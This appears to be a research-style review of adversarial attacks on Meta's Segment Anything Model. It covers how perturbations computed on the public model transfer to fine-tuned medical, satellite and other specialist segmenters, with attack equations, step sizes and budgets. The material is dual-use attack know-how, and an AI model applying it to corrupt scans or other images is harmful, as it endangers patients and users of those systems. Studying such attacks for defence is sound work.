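# Adversarial transfer from the Segment Anything Model to segmentation models fine-tuned from it

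## What is the Segment Anything Model, and how are other models built from it?

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a neural network that outlines objects in images. Meta AI released it in April 2023 and published its trained weights, which anyone may download and modify. Developers have since built many specialist models from it, for example to outline organs in CT scans, ground cover in aerial photographs, or animals that blend into their surroundings. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means starting from SAM's weights and training further on images from their own field. The specialist model therefore inherits a great deal from SAM, which creates a security risk. An attacker can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that disrupts the public SAM, and adding this pattern to an image often makes a specialist model fail too, even when the attacker has never seen that model's weights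 or training data.

### Segmentation from prompts

Image segmentation divides an image into parts by assigning every pixel to a class or an object. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several versions of the task. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class label, such as "road" or "liver". Instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class, so two adjacent cars get two outlines. Panoptic segmentation combines both. In interactive segmentation, a person marks an object with clicks or a box and then corrects the result. The output for one object is a mask, a grid the size of the image with 1 for each pixel in the object and 0 elsewhere.

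SAM grew out of interactive segmentation. A user or another program supplies an image and a prompt (a point, a box or a rough mask), and SAM returns a mask of whatever the prompt indicates. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) call this promptable segmentation in *Segment Anything*, and they required a sensible mask even when the prompt is ambiguous. A click on a shirt may refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so for a single click SAM produces three candidate masks and estimates the quality of each.

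### The three parts of SAM

The image encoder performs most of SAM's computation. It is a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that cuts an image into small square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and updates the vectors through a stack of blocks that combine information across patches. SAM rescales and pads every image to 1024 × 1024 pixels and divides it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid. The encoder outputs 256 numbers for each patch, and the resulting 64 × 64 × 256 array, about a million numbers, is the image's embedding.

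The prompt encoder turns clicks and boxes into vectors of length 256. It represents a point by a code for its position plus a learned vector that marks it as "object" or "background", and a box by two opposite corners. The mask decoder then combines the prompt vectors with the embedding in two layers, each of which updates the prompt vectors using the embedding and the embedding using the prompt vectors. Finally, the decoder enlarges the result and computes whether each location belongs to the object.

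Meta released the image encoder in three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, which have 12, 24 and 32 transformer blocks. *Adapting SAM with Dynamic Similarity Graphs* (2025) gives their parameter counts as 91 million, 308 million and 632 million; other papers' figures differ by a few million. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) counts about 6,000 parameters in the prompt encoder and about 4 million in the mask decoder of MedSAM, a medical model with SAM's three-part design, made by fine-tuning SAM on more than a million medical images and masks. The image encoder therefore holds roughly 95 percent of the parameters in the smallest version of SAM and more than 99 percent in the largest.

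The encoder runs once per image, before any prompting. Mintun and colleagues report that each prompt then takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, which is fast enough for interactive use. Every mask for an image depends on the same embedding, so if someone corrupts that embedding, changing the prompt won't restore it.

### What Meta released

Meta published SAM under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The official code repository offers trained weights for all three encoder sizes, as *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023) notes. Meta has since released two successors, SAM 2 and SAM 3.

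Meta AI released SAM's training dataset, SA-1B, alongside the model but on narrower terms. It contains 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, and Meta AI's *SA-1B Dataset* (2023) restricts it to research purposes under a separate data licence. No earlier collection held enough masks to train such a model, so the team used SAM to help make its own. Professional annotators first outlined objects with an early version of SAM, producing 4.3 million masks in 120,000 images. They then concentrated on objects that the model had missed and added 5.9 million more. Finally, the team generated masks without annotators by prompting SAM with a grid of 32 × 32 points on each image and keeping the stable masks that SAM predicted with confidence. SA-1B contains only these automatically generated masks.

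According to TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, the masks have no class labels, so SAM learned to find the boundaries of objects but not to identify them. A hospital that wants the liver and spleen marked separately and automatically on every scan needs more than SAM. Mintun and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to design simple prompts for semantic segmentation, and they expected specialist tools to outperform SAM in their own domains.

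### From SAM to a downstream model

A downstream model is a specialist model built from SAM. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure as fine-tuning the image encoder and training the small prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch for the new task. Developers differ mainly in how much of the image encoder they change.

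Some models built from SAM keep its image encoder frozen, meaning that training doesn't change the encoder's weights. *How to Efficiently Adapt Large Segmentation Model(SAM) to Medical Images* (2023) does this and adds new prediction heads, ranging from a small transformer to a linear layer, that produce medical masks without prompts. Given the same input image, such a model computes exactly the same embedding as the public SAM.

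*ALPS* (2024), a labelling and pre-training scheme for satellite and aerial images, reuses SAM more loosely. It runs the unmodified SAM over the images to propose masks and uses SAM's encoder to extract features for each mask. A segmenter trained on the output need not contain any of SAM's weights, so a model described as "based on SAM" may not share SAM's encoder.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the encoder's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into the output W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

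W = W₀ + BA

Here B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the developer picks a small rank r. B starts at zero, so the adapted layer initially behaves exactly like the original. Training adjusts only A and B. The layer's output is W₀x + BAx, up to a constant scaling factor on the added term.

Updating the full matrix means training d × k numbers, while LoRA trains r × (d + k). In SAM's ViT-B encoder, each patch vector has 768 entries inside the blocks, so a square attention matrix holds 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With r = 4, LoRA trains 4 × (768 + 768) = 6,144 numbers, about 1 percent as many. If a developer adapts two such matrices in each of the 12 blocks, the total is 147,456, less than 0.2 percent of the encoder. Training so few parameters can still change the output a lot, because the entries of A and B can grow large. However, a rank of 4 limits the added term to changing a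 layer's output in at most four independent directions out of 768.

Once training ends, the developer can add BA into W₀ and store a single matrix, so the finished model runs no slower than SAM. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAMed, a medical model that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The medical model that Xia and colleagues attacked also uses LoRA. It segments organs in abdominal CT scans, with LoRA on the ViT-B encoder and a fully retrained decoder.

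Adapters are the other common choice. An adapter is a small extra layer, usually with a narrow middle, that the developer inserts into a transformer block and trains while the rest of the block stays frozen. Because the adapter sits in the path of the computation, it can't be merged into the existing weights and adds a delay. Hu and colleagues found that adapters slowed the language model GPT-2 medium by 21 to 30 percent when it processed one short input at a time.

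SAM-Adapter applies this method to things that SAM segments badly, such as camouflaged animals and shadows. In the versions that Xia and colleagues tested, adapters modify the ViT-H encoder and the decoder is again fully retrained. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Forest Floor Segmentation* (2025) adapts SAM to drone photographs of forest floors. It freezes the ViT-H encoder, adds adapters or LoRA modules to every block, and retrains the decoder to output one mask per ground-cover category.

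Full fine-tuning starts from SAM's weights and lets training change all of them freely, so nothing in the method keeps the result close to the original model. It needs far more memory during training than methods that train fewer parameters, and the developer has to store a complete copy of the model for each task. With a ViT-H encoder, each copy has more than 600 million parameters, which helps explain the appeal of the other methods.

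### Adversarial examples and the basic attack

An adversarial example is an input that looks normal to a person but causes a model to give a wrong output. An attacker usually makes one by adding a small perturbation δ to a clean image x. The most common way to define "small" is the ℓ∞ (l-infinity) norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε caps it:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

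Colour values run from 0 to 255. With ε = 10, an attack may change a value of 120 to anything from 110 to 130. The same limit applies separately to each colour channel of each pixel. It does not restrict how many pixels change, and most attacks alter nearly all of them.

The attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that does the most damage. A loss function L measures the damage, for instance as the difference between the model's output f(x) on the clean image and its output f(x + δ) on the perturbed one. Training a network means computing how the loss varies with the weights and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The attack instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient ∇L, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each pixel value. It then uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the loss increases.

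The fast gradient sign method does this in one step: it raises each value by ε where the slope is positive and lowers it by ε where the slope is negative. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

"Sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. "Clip" moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. Xia and colleagues used ten steps with α = 2 and ε = 10. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 whose slope stays positive rises by 2 in each of the first five steps, reaching 130, and clipping holds it there for the remaining five.

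The attacker needs a model's weights to compute the gradient. If that model is also the target, the attack is white-box. If the attacker does not have the target's weights, they can compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and try it on the target, called the victim. The perturbation transfers if it succeeds on the victim.

Plain I-FGSM transfers poorly, because the steps follow details of the surrogate's gradient that other models do not share. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, smooths them out by keeping a running total g of past gradients and stepping in the direction of the total:

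gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δₜ₊₁ = clip( δₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

Dividing the gradient by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, gives each step's gradient the same overall weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the running total carries over to the next step. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient at one pixel is 4, then 3, then −2, in some small unit. I-FGSM would raise the pixel twice and then lower it. The running total is 4, then 7, then 5, which is never negative, so MI-FGSM raises the pixel all three times.

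Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from momentum in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed perturbations on the classifier ResNet-50, with ε = 16 and ten steps, and recorded how often other models misclassified the resulting images. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself almost every time, with or without momentum. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, momentum raised the success rate from 36.5 to 57.9 percent. On a vision transformer, the rate rose from only 7.5 to 14.5 percent. Neither of these models shares weights with ResNet-50, whereas a model fine-tuned from SAM with LoRA or adapters still contains SAM's encoder weights, either frozen or merged with a low-rank update. This makes the public SAM an attractive surrogate for attacking such models.

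### How researchers score the damage

Unlike a classifier, a segmentation model can be partly right about an image, and each field has its own way of scoring how accurate it is. Most of these scores are based on the overlap between the predicted mask and the true one.

If an object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 belong to the object, the model has marked 20 pixels wrongly and missed 40. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true masks by the total area they cover together, here 60 by 120 pixels. The Dice score divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two masks' areas. Both scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and many papers multiply them by 100.

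| Score | Calculation in the example | Result | A successful attack makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) | 0.50 | fall |
| Dice | (2 × 60) / (80 + 100) | 0.67 | fall |
| Recall | 60 / 100 | 0.60 | fall |
| Mean absolute error | (20 + 40) / 1,000 | 0.06 | rise |
| Balanced error rate | (40/100 + 20/900) / 2 | 21.1% | rise |

For a single pair of masks, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two metrics always rank predictions in the same order. Dice is higher whenever the masks overlap only partly, so a Dice score from one paper is not directly comparable with an IoU from another. Papers also report mean IoU (mIoU), which is usually an average over classes, though Mintun and colleagues average over individual masks.

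Recall is the share of the true object that the model finds. For road maps, it is the share of real road pixels that the model marks as road. False alarms do not affect recall, so a model that marked the entire image in the example above would have a recall of 1 but an IoU of only 0.1.

Mean absolute error is the average difference per pixel between the prediction and the true mask. It also works when the model outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It can be misleadingly low when the object is small. In the example, a completely blank prediction scores only 0.10. The balanced error rate (BER), the usual score for shadow detection, corrects for this by averaging the error on object pixels and the error on background pixels, so the blank prediction scores 50 percent. Xia and colleagues expand BER as "bit error rate", a telecommunications term, but its standard meaning for shadow masks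 is balanced error rate.

The structure measure, written Sα, is common in work on camouflaged objects. It is a weighted average, usually with equal weights, of two scores for how similar a prediction is to the correct mask. The first compares them over the object and the background, each as a whole, and the second divides the image into four regions and compares the pattern within each. Higher is better, up to a maximum of 1. A prediction that keeps the object's shape scores higher than one made of scattered pixels with the same total error.

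The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart the outlines of the predicted and true masks are. It is the largest distance from any point on either mask to the nearest point on the other, so lower is better. It is very sensitive to stray pixels. If a model outlines a kidney perfectly but adds a speck 100 pixels away, Dice hardly changes, while the Hausdorff distance rises to 100. For this reason, many medical papers replace the maximum with the 95th percentile, as Zhu and colleagues explain. If an attack erases the predicted mask entirely, there are no points to measure from and the distance is undefined, so the average Hausdorff distance under attack depends partly on what value researchers assign to those cases.

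## How have attackers fooled the Segment Anything Model itself?

Researchers began attacking SAM within about a month of its release. The first attacks erased the mask for one known prompt. By the end of 2023, attackers were targeting the encoder's embedding, which every mask depends on. This change matters for downstream models because their developers usually replace SAM's decoder but keep much of its encoder.

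### Erasing the mask for one prompt

The first attack came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*. An attack on a classifier tries to change the label, but SAM's masks have no labels, so the team set out to make the mask disappear. SAM's decoder computes a score for every pixel and counts the pixel as part of the object if the score is above zero. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that pushes the scores well below zero, by minimising this loss:

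L(δ) = ‖ max( SAM(prompt, x + δ), −10 ) + 10 ‖²

A pixel with a score of 6 adds 16² = 256 to the loss, while a pixel at −10 or lower adds nothing. The team chose −10 because SAM's scores for background pixels are often around that value. They call the loss ClipMSE, for clipped mean squared error. Without the clipping, a background pixel at −15 would add 25 to the loss, and part of the perturbation would go toward raising that score to −10.

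Ten steps of I-FGSM with ε = 8 reduced mean IoU from 100 to 4.9 percent. Most papers on SAM call this method PGD (projected gradient descent). Without clipping, mean IoU fell only to 16.4 percent, and with a single large step it fell to 48.1 percent. These scores compare SAM's masks before and after the attack, so an unperturbed image scores 100 percent even if SAM's mask for it is poor.

An attacker can also use this approach to create masks. Zhang and colleagues got SAM to mark an entire image as one object, to return a circular or square mask for a click on a dog, and to produce a cow-shaped mask from a picture of a dog. They present these as examples and don't report a success rate.

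These attacks assume that the attacker knows where the user will click. When the team made a perturbation for one click and tested it with another, mean IoU was 42 percent. They suspected that the perturbation mainly damaged the area around the chosen click, so they attacked many clicks at once, which takes more computation. Mean IoU on a new click dropped to 12.5 percent with 100 clicks and 9.7 percent with 400. Clicks are also only one kind of prompt. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that perturbations made for clicks or boxes hardly affected masks for text prompts, which some SAM-like models accept, and that a perturbation made for a text prompt did little against boxes.

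*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows which object to hide but not where the user will click on it. The attack places an evenly spaced grid of points over a rectangle around the object and averages the ClipMSE loss over them. On ViT-B with ε = 2, random clicks inside the rectangle gave a mean IoU of 3.0 percent, compared with 20.6 percent when the perturbation targeted only the rectangle's centre.

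### Attacking the embedding

An attacker who corrupts the embedding doesn't have to guess the prompt. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, dropped both the prompt and the decoder from the objective. If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, their attack is:

maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker maximises the squared distance between the perturbed and clean embeddings, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. This requires no labels or masks, but the attack must start from a small random perturbation. At δ = 0 the two embeddings are identical and the distance is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to move in.

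Croce and Hein attacked SAM's ViT-H encoder with 100 steps of APGD, a version of I-FGSM that adjusts its step size automatically. They tested SAM on 589 objects in 100 images from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with detailed annotations, giving it a single click well inside each object. On the clean images, SAM's masks had a mean IoU of 59.9 percent with the annotations. The table shows the mean IoU under attack, both for perturbations computed separately for each image and for one universal perturbation added to every image.

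| Mean IoU (%) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbation per image | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| One universal perturbation | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Changing each pixel value by at most 1 out of 255 cut SAM's score by more than 70 percent. In the examples Croce and Hein show, adding clicks generally didn't restore the mask, even with four on the object and four off it. Box prompts mostly failed too, except that the attack couldn't completely erase the correct mask when the box surrounded the entire image.

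SAM's code includes an option that gave some protection by segmenting several crops of the image separately and merging the results. A perturbation optimised for the whole image works less well on a crop, so SAM could still find some objects, especially small ones. Croce and Hein got around this by computing most of the attack's steps on random crops. The new perturbation worked better against the multi-crop option and was only slightly weaker against SAM's normal mode.

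### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation needs a larger budget, but the attacker computes it only once and can then add it to any image. Croce and Hein computed theirs from 100 training images, summing the gradients over a random batch of ten at each step, and tested it on different images.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SAM Meets UAP*, first tried to extend Attack-SAM in a similar way, by switching to a different training image at every step. With ε = 10, this left mean IoU at 59.5 percent on new images, while plain random noise left it at 87.0 percent. They suspected that the attack failed because its goal changed with every image. Their alternative treats the perturbation as an image in its own right and uses contrastive learning, a training method that pulls some embeddings together and pushes others apart:

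L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / ( exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here q is the embedding of the perturbation alone, k₊ is the embedding of the perturbation added to a random photograph, and the kᵢ are embeddings of ordinary photographs. All are scaled to length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The constant τ, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. Minimising L makes the encoder give a perturbed photograph almost the same embedding as the perturbation alone.

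This lowered mean IoU to 15.0 percent. In the encoder's output, the perturbation and its sum with a photograph had a cosine similarity of 0.87. A photograph and its own perturbed version had a similarity of only 0.40, lower than the 0.55 typical of two unrelated photographs.

Croce and Hein also changed images at every step, and their universal perturbation worked well. This suggests that changing images was not the main problem in the failed attempt. A more likely cause is that that attempt targeted SAM's masks instead of its embeddings, although the two teams used different images and scored their results differently.

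In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) nevertheless built a strong universal attack on the decoder's output. For each training image, they give SAM ten random prompts and merge the resulting masks into one map of the image's objects. The attack then pushes the scores of object pixels below zero and those of background pixels above it. A second part of the loss encourages changes to the image's fine detail and discourages changes to its coarse structure, because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

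Each perturbation was made from 100 images with ε = 10 and tested on 2,000 others. On ADE20K, mean IoU fell from 65.4 to 0.4 percent with clicks and from 74.6 to 4.9 percent with boxes. A universal version of Attack-SAM lowered mean IoU with clicks by only 2.9 points. The choice of training images also mattered. On the varied photographs of SA-1B, SAM's mean IoU was 22.1 percent under a perturbation made from Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and 0.1 percent under one made from SA-1B itself.

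### Carrying an attack to a different encoder

Most of the results so far are white-box. Transferring an attack to another encoder is much harder, even within the SAM family. When Shen and colleagues computed their basic region attack on ViT-B and tested it on ViT-H with ε = 8, mean IoU was still 40.8 percent.

They reduced this to 9.3 percent by randomly altering the image during the attack. At each step they add a little noise, convert the image into its component frequencies, multiply each frequency by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and convert the result back into an image. They repeat this several times and average the resulting updates. A perturbation that works on all these versions of the image depends less on the peculiarities of one encoder.

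Lu and colleagues focused on the direction in which the attack moves the embedding. They wanted to stop people from cutting out and reusing pictures without permission, so they needed a perturbation that would work on any segmenter. They compared untargeted attacks, which push the embedding away from the clean one, with targeted attacks, which pull it towards the embedding of another picture. Both changed the surrogate's embeddings. On a second model with a similar design and similar training data, the untargeted attack had little effect, while the targeted one changed the embeddings about as much as on the surrogate. Their explanation is that moving away from the clean embedding may produce only meaningless noise for another encoder, while both encoders can recognise the features of a natural-looking picture.

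The UAD attack uses a warped version of the original image as its target. It first shifts the pixels to change the image's structure as much as possible, while keeping local patterns intact and the result within reach of a small perturbation. It then adds a perturbation to the original image that moves its embedding towards that of the warped image and away from that of the original. In some examples, SAM's masks followed the warped shapes instead of the real ones.

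Liu, Shen and Zhao (2024), in *Region-Guided Attack on the Segment Anything Model*, also use a target, but an artificial one. They run SAM once on the clean image, cut the large segments into square blocks, enlarge the small ones, and fill each piece with a random colour. The attack brings the image's embedding closer to that of this coloured map, while randomly moving, rotating and scaling the image between steps.

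The table compares these attacks on 1,000 images with nearly 99,000 masks. All of them use ViT-B as the surrogate and ε = 8. The scores measure overlap with the masks provided in SA-1B.

| Attack | ViT-B (white-box) | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many clicks | 68.1 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| TAP, an untargeted embedding attack | 63.5 | 75.1 | 77.4 |
| AA, a targeted embedding attack | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.9 |
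| UAD | 51.5 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Region-guided attack | 26.6 | 28.6 | 31.0 |

Liu and colleagues probably copied their figures for the older attacks from Lu and colleagues instead of running the attacks again, because the two sets match to the last digit. In their own tests of the method's parts, mean IoU on ViT-H was 74.5 percent with the coloured map but without momentum or the random transformations, and 33.2 percent with momentum and the transformations but without the map. Adding only momentum to the map made almost no difference, so the transformations account for nearly all of the transfer, much as the random frequency changes did for Shen and colleagues.

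This weakens the case that transfer depends on having a good target. Without the map, the attack presumably just pushes the embedding away from the clean one, which Lu and colleagues found transfers badly. Not every transformation helps, however, as UAD became slightly less effective when Lu and colleagues added random resizing and padding.

The white-box scores in the table are also far higher than those in earlier papers. Attack-SAM leaves ViT-B at 68.1 percent here, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 4.9 percent. One difference is that the original attack erased the mask for a single known click, while this version targets clicks across the whole image. The newer tests also include box prompts, and even a useless mask that fills the box will often overlap substantially with the object. The scores can therefore be used to rank attacks within one test, but not to compare results between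 papers.

### HQ-SAM, MobileSAM and other variants

Shen and colleagues also tested their transferable attack on several models that other developers had derived from SAM or built as faster alternatives to it. They computed every perturbation on SAM's ViT-B encoder.

| Victim | Mean IoU (%) at ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM, ViT-B | 51.6 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| HQ-SAM, ViT-L | 69.3 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
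| HQ-SAM, ViT-H | 71.0 | 29.5 | 37.1 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| FastSAM, small | 40.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 |
| FastSAM, large | 67.5 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| EfficientSAM, small | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| EfficientSAM, tiny | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |

HQ-SAM adds a small module to SAM for more precise outlines. The attack damaged its ViT-B version most, almost erasing the masks at ε = 8. Shen and colleagues attribute HQ-SAM's vulnerability to its architectural similarity to SAM. They point out that HQ-SAM's two larger versions performed worst at ε = 8 and slightly better at ε = 16, much as SAM's ViT-H did.

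Shared weights are probably a better explanation for the ViT-B version. HQ-SAM's developers froze SAM's original weights and trained only the additions, so this version contains the same encoder the attackers used to compute the perturbation. The larger versions have the same general design but different weights, and they retained more of their masks.

MobileSAM replaces SAM's encoder with a much smaller one trained to reproduce the original's output (distillation). The perturbation carried over only partly, and MobileSAM still had a mean IoU of 57.0 percent at ε = 8. Its encoder gives similar embeddings to SAM's for clean images but has its own weights and design. MobileSAM itself is not robust, though. Zhou and colleagues lowered its click score on ADE20K from 63.8 to 0.8 percent with a universal perturbation that they apparently computed on MobileSAM.

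EfficientSAM's results are harder to interpret because its scores are very low but hardly change between ε = 2 and ε = 16. This suggests that something other than the perturbation is keeping them low. If Shen and colleagues compared its masks with those of the original SAM, for example, ordinary disagreement between the two models would lower the scores even on clean images. They don't report scores for clean images, so readers can't check this from their table.

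Two other experiments fit the explanation based on shared weights. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks transferred strongly in every direction between SAM, HQ-SAM and PerSAM, which adapts SAM to a particular object from one example. All three use the ViT-B backbone. Croce and Hein tried their universal perturbation on SEEM, another promptable segmenter. Even at ε = 8, SEEM's output stayed mostly stable, with some mild damage. This did not surprise them, since SEEM's encoder differs considerably from SAM's.

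### From other models to SAM

Attackers have also tried the reverse, using a more conventional model as the surrogate and SAM as the victim. Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. The perturbation removed several of SAM's masks but left many in place. Zhang and colleagues show this result only in example pictures.

In *TranSegPGD*, Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a semantic segmenter, PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, as their surrogate instead. Their method gives more weight to pixels whose predictions already differ greatly from those on the clean image, because they expect these to transfer better. They plot SAM's mean IoU on the resulting images and report that their method degrades SAM's performance significantly more than standard transfer attacks such as MI-FGSM.

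Their tests between conventional segmenters also show that attacks transfer much better when the models share a backbone. With ordinary I-FGSM and ε = 8, perturbations from PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the score of DeepLabV3, which has the same backbone, from 78.2 to 5.1 percent. They lowered the score of PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone only from 79.1 to 36.9 percent. Changing the rest of the model gave much less protection than changing the backbone, and most downstream models of SAM keep the encoder and change the decoder.

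### Tests on Meta's online demo

Two teams uploaded perturbed images to Meta's public SAM demo, where they couldn't see or control how the images were processed. Shen and colleagues picked a few images by hand and computed perturbations on ViT-B with ε = 8. Some of the perturbations worked, but not for every click in the target region, and the demo was harder to fool than the models the team ran itself. The team suggested that the demo might preprocess images or use some other countermeasure.

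Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the region-guided attack at ε = 4. In their examples, it disrupted masks for clicks, boxes and segment-everything mode on images where Attack-SAM and UAD mostly failed. Neither team measured a success rate, so these tests show that such an attack can work on a live service but not how often it does.

### No specialist models yet

None of these teams tested a medical, satellite or other specialist model fine-tuned from SAM. Zhou and colleagues warn that their attack could threaten medical image analysis, but they tested it on general-purpose models with images of everyday scenes. HQ-SAM comes closest to a downstream model, but it does the same task as SAM on the same kinds of images. In 2024, Xia and colleagues introduced UMI-GRAT, an attack on fine-tuned models that they also tested across SAM's encoder sizes. Other researchers have since attacked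 SAM 2 and SAM 3.

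## What does the attacker know, and why can a perturbation survive fine-tuning?

In October 2024, Xia and colleagues presented the first attack on models fine-tuned from SAM that requires only the public SAM and the image to be altered. They define what the attacker has and analyze how fine-tuning affects the gradient that the attacker relies on.

### What the attacker has and lacks

Call the public model f_s. A developer starts from its weights and trains on a private dataset D_τ for some task τ, such as outlining organs, which produces the victim model f_τ. The attacker has a clean image x and computes a perturbation from that image and the public model alone:

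δ = A(f_s, x), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here A is the attack method. The attacker wants δ to make this quantity as large as possible:

L_τ( f_τ(x), f_τ(x + δ) )

The loss L_τ measures how much the victim's output changes, so the attack needs no correct mask. The attacker can't compute L_τ because it depends on the victim, so they have to maximise another quantity that they can compute and hope that L_τ rises with it.

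The attacker does not have the victim model's weights, retrained decoder, or training images and masks, and never sees its output. This rules out query attacks, in which the attacker sends the victim many slightly different images and learns from the outputs. Xia and colleagues point out that such attacks also take thousands of queries, which makes them slow and conspicuous.

The victim's decoder is usually new, so Xia and colleagues attack SAM's embedding, as Croce and Hein did, and expect the victim's embedding to shift with it.

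They call this a black-box attack, but the attacker knows more than that term suggests. Demontis, Melis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). The table applies their scheme to SAM.

| Part of the victim | White-box | Black-box, as Demontis and colleagues define it | Attack through SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known | Unknown, but the attacker collects similar data | Unknown |
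| Input features | Known | Known (pixels) | Known (pixels) |
| Model type and training objective | Known | Unknown | Encoder design largely known, the rest unknown |
| Trained weights | Known | Unknown | Unknown, but the starting weights are public |

An attacker who has SAM's original weights can know most of the fine-tuned encoder. In the earlier LoRA example, training adds less than 0.2 percent to the encoder's parameter count, and the attacker has all the other parameters. This is a grey-box setting, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the victim model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge, and slides by Vassilev list three levels of knowledge, white-box, grey-box and black-box.

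Just knowing which public model the developer started from helps an attacker. Xia and colleagues computed ordinary MI-FGSM perturbations on SAM's ViT-B encoder. Under these perturbations, SAM's mean IoU was 5.2 percent with ViT-B, but 24.1 percent with ViT-L and 35.0 percent with ViT-H. Names such as MedSAM and SAMed indicate the base model, and research papers often state the encoder size, but a commercial product may reveal neither.

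The attacker also needs the image and a way to replace it with the altered version. This is easy for someone who uploads their own photograph to an online service, but someone who wants to corrupt a hospital's CT scans has to get access to them before the model processes them. Without the image, an attacker has to use a universal perturbation instead.

### When the encoder stays frozen

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, apply the same threat model to video. They distinguish victim models in which the developer freezes the public encoder and trains a new head (the part that turns embeddings into predictions) from those in which the developer also changes the encoder.

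If the encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, the attacker has white-box access to the largest part of the victim model. As long as the image reaches the encoder unaltered, the perturbation shifts the embedding exactly as much as it does in the attacker's copy. The attacker is uncertain only about how the new head will respond.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers and the attack moves it from (1, 1) to (1, 6). A head that uses only the first number gives the same prediction as before, while a head that uses both may fail. A SAM embedding has about a million numbers, and an encoder attack usually changes very many of them. A useful head is unlikely to ignore all these changes, but the attack does not guarantee that it will respond to them.

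Lu, Yu and colleagues tested both frozen and fine-tuned encoders in models that find when actions start and end in a video. They computed MI-FGSM perturbations on the public VideoMAE encoder with ε = 8. Three detectors that use this encoder frozen fell from a mean average precision of about 50 percent to about 7 percent. A fourth, AdaTAD, which fine-tunes the encoder, fell from 53.2 to 19.2 percent. The smaller drop is consistent with fine-tuning giving some protection, but AdaTAD also differs from the others in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

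### When fine-tuning changes the encoder

If the developer updates the encoder, the attacker's gradient no longer matches the victim's. To show how, Xia and colleagues split the encoder into m consecutive blocks. In the public SAM, block i turns the previous block's output into its own:

yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), where y₀ is the image

They write the fine-tuned block as the original block plus an update:

yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + hᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

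This requires no assumption about the training method, because hᵢ is the difference between the new and old blocks' outputs for the same input. For a single linear layer with LoRA, hᵢ is the added term BAx.

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is the product of the slopes of the loss and of all the blocks, from the last back to the first. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of slopes of the original block (its Jacobian) and Hᵢ the matrix of slopes of the update. An attacker with full access to the victim would compute:

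g_victim = ∇L · (Jₘ + Hₘ) · … · (J₁ + H₁)

An attacker who has only SAM doesn't know the H terms and computes:

g_SAM = ∇L · Jₘ · … · J₁

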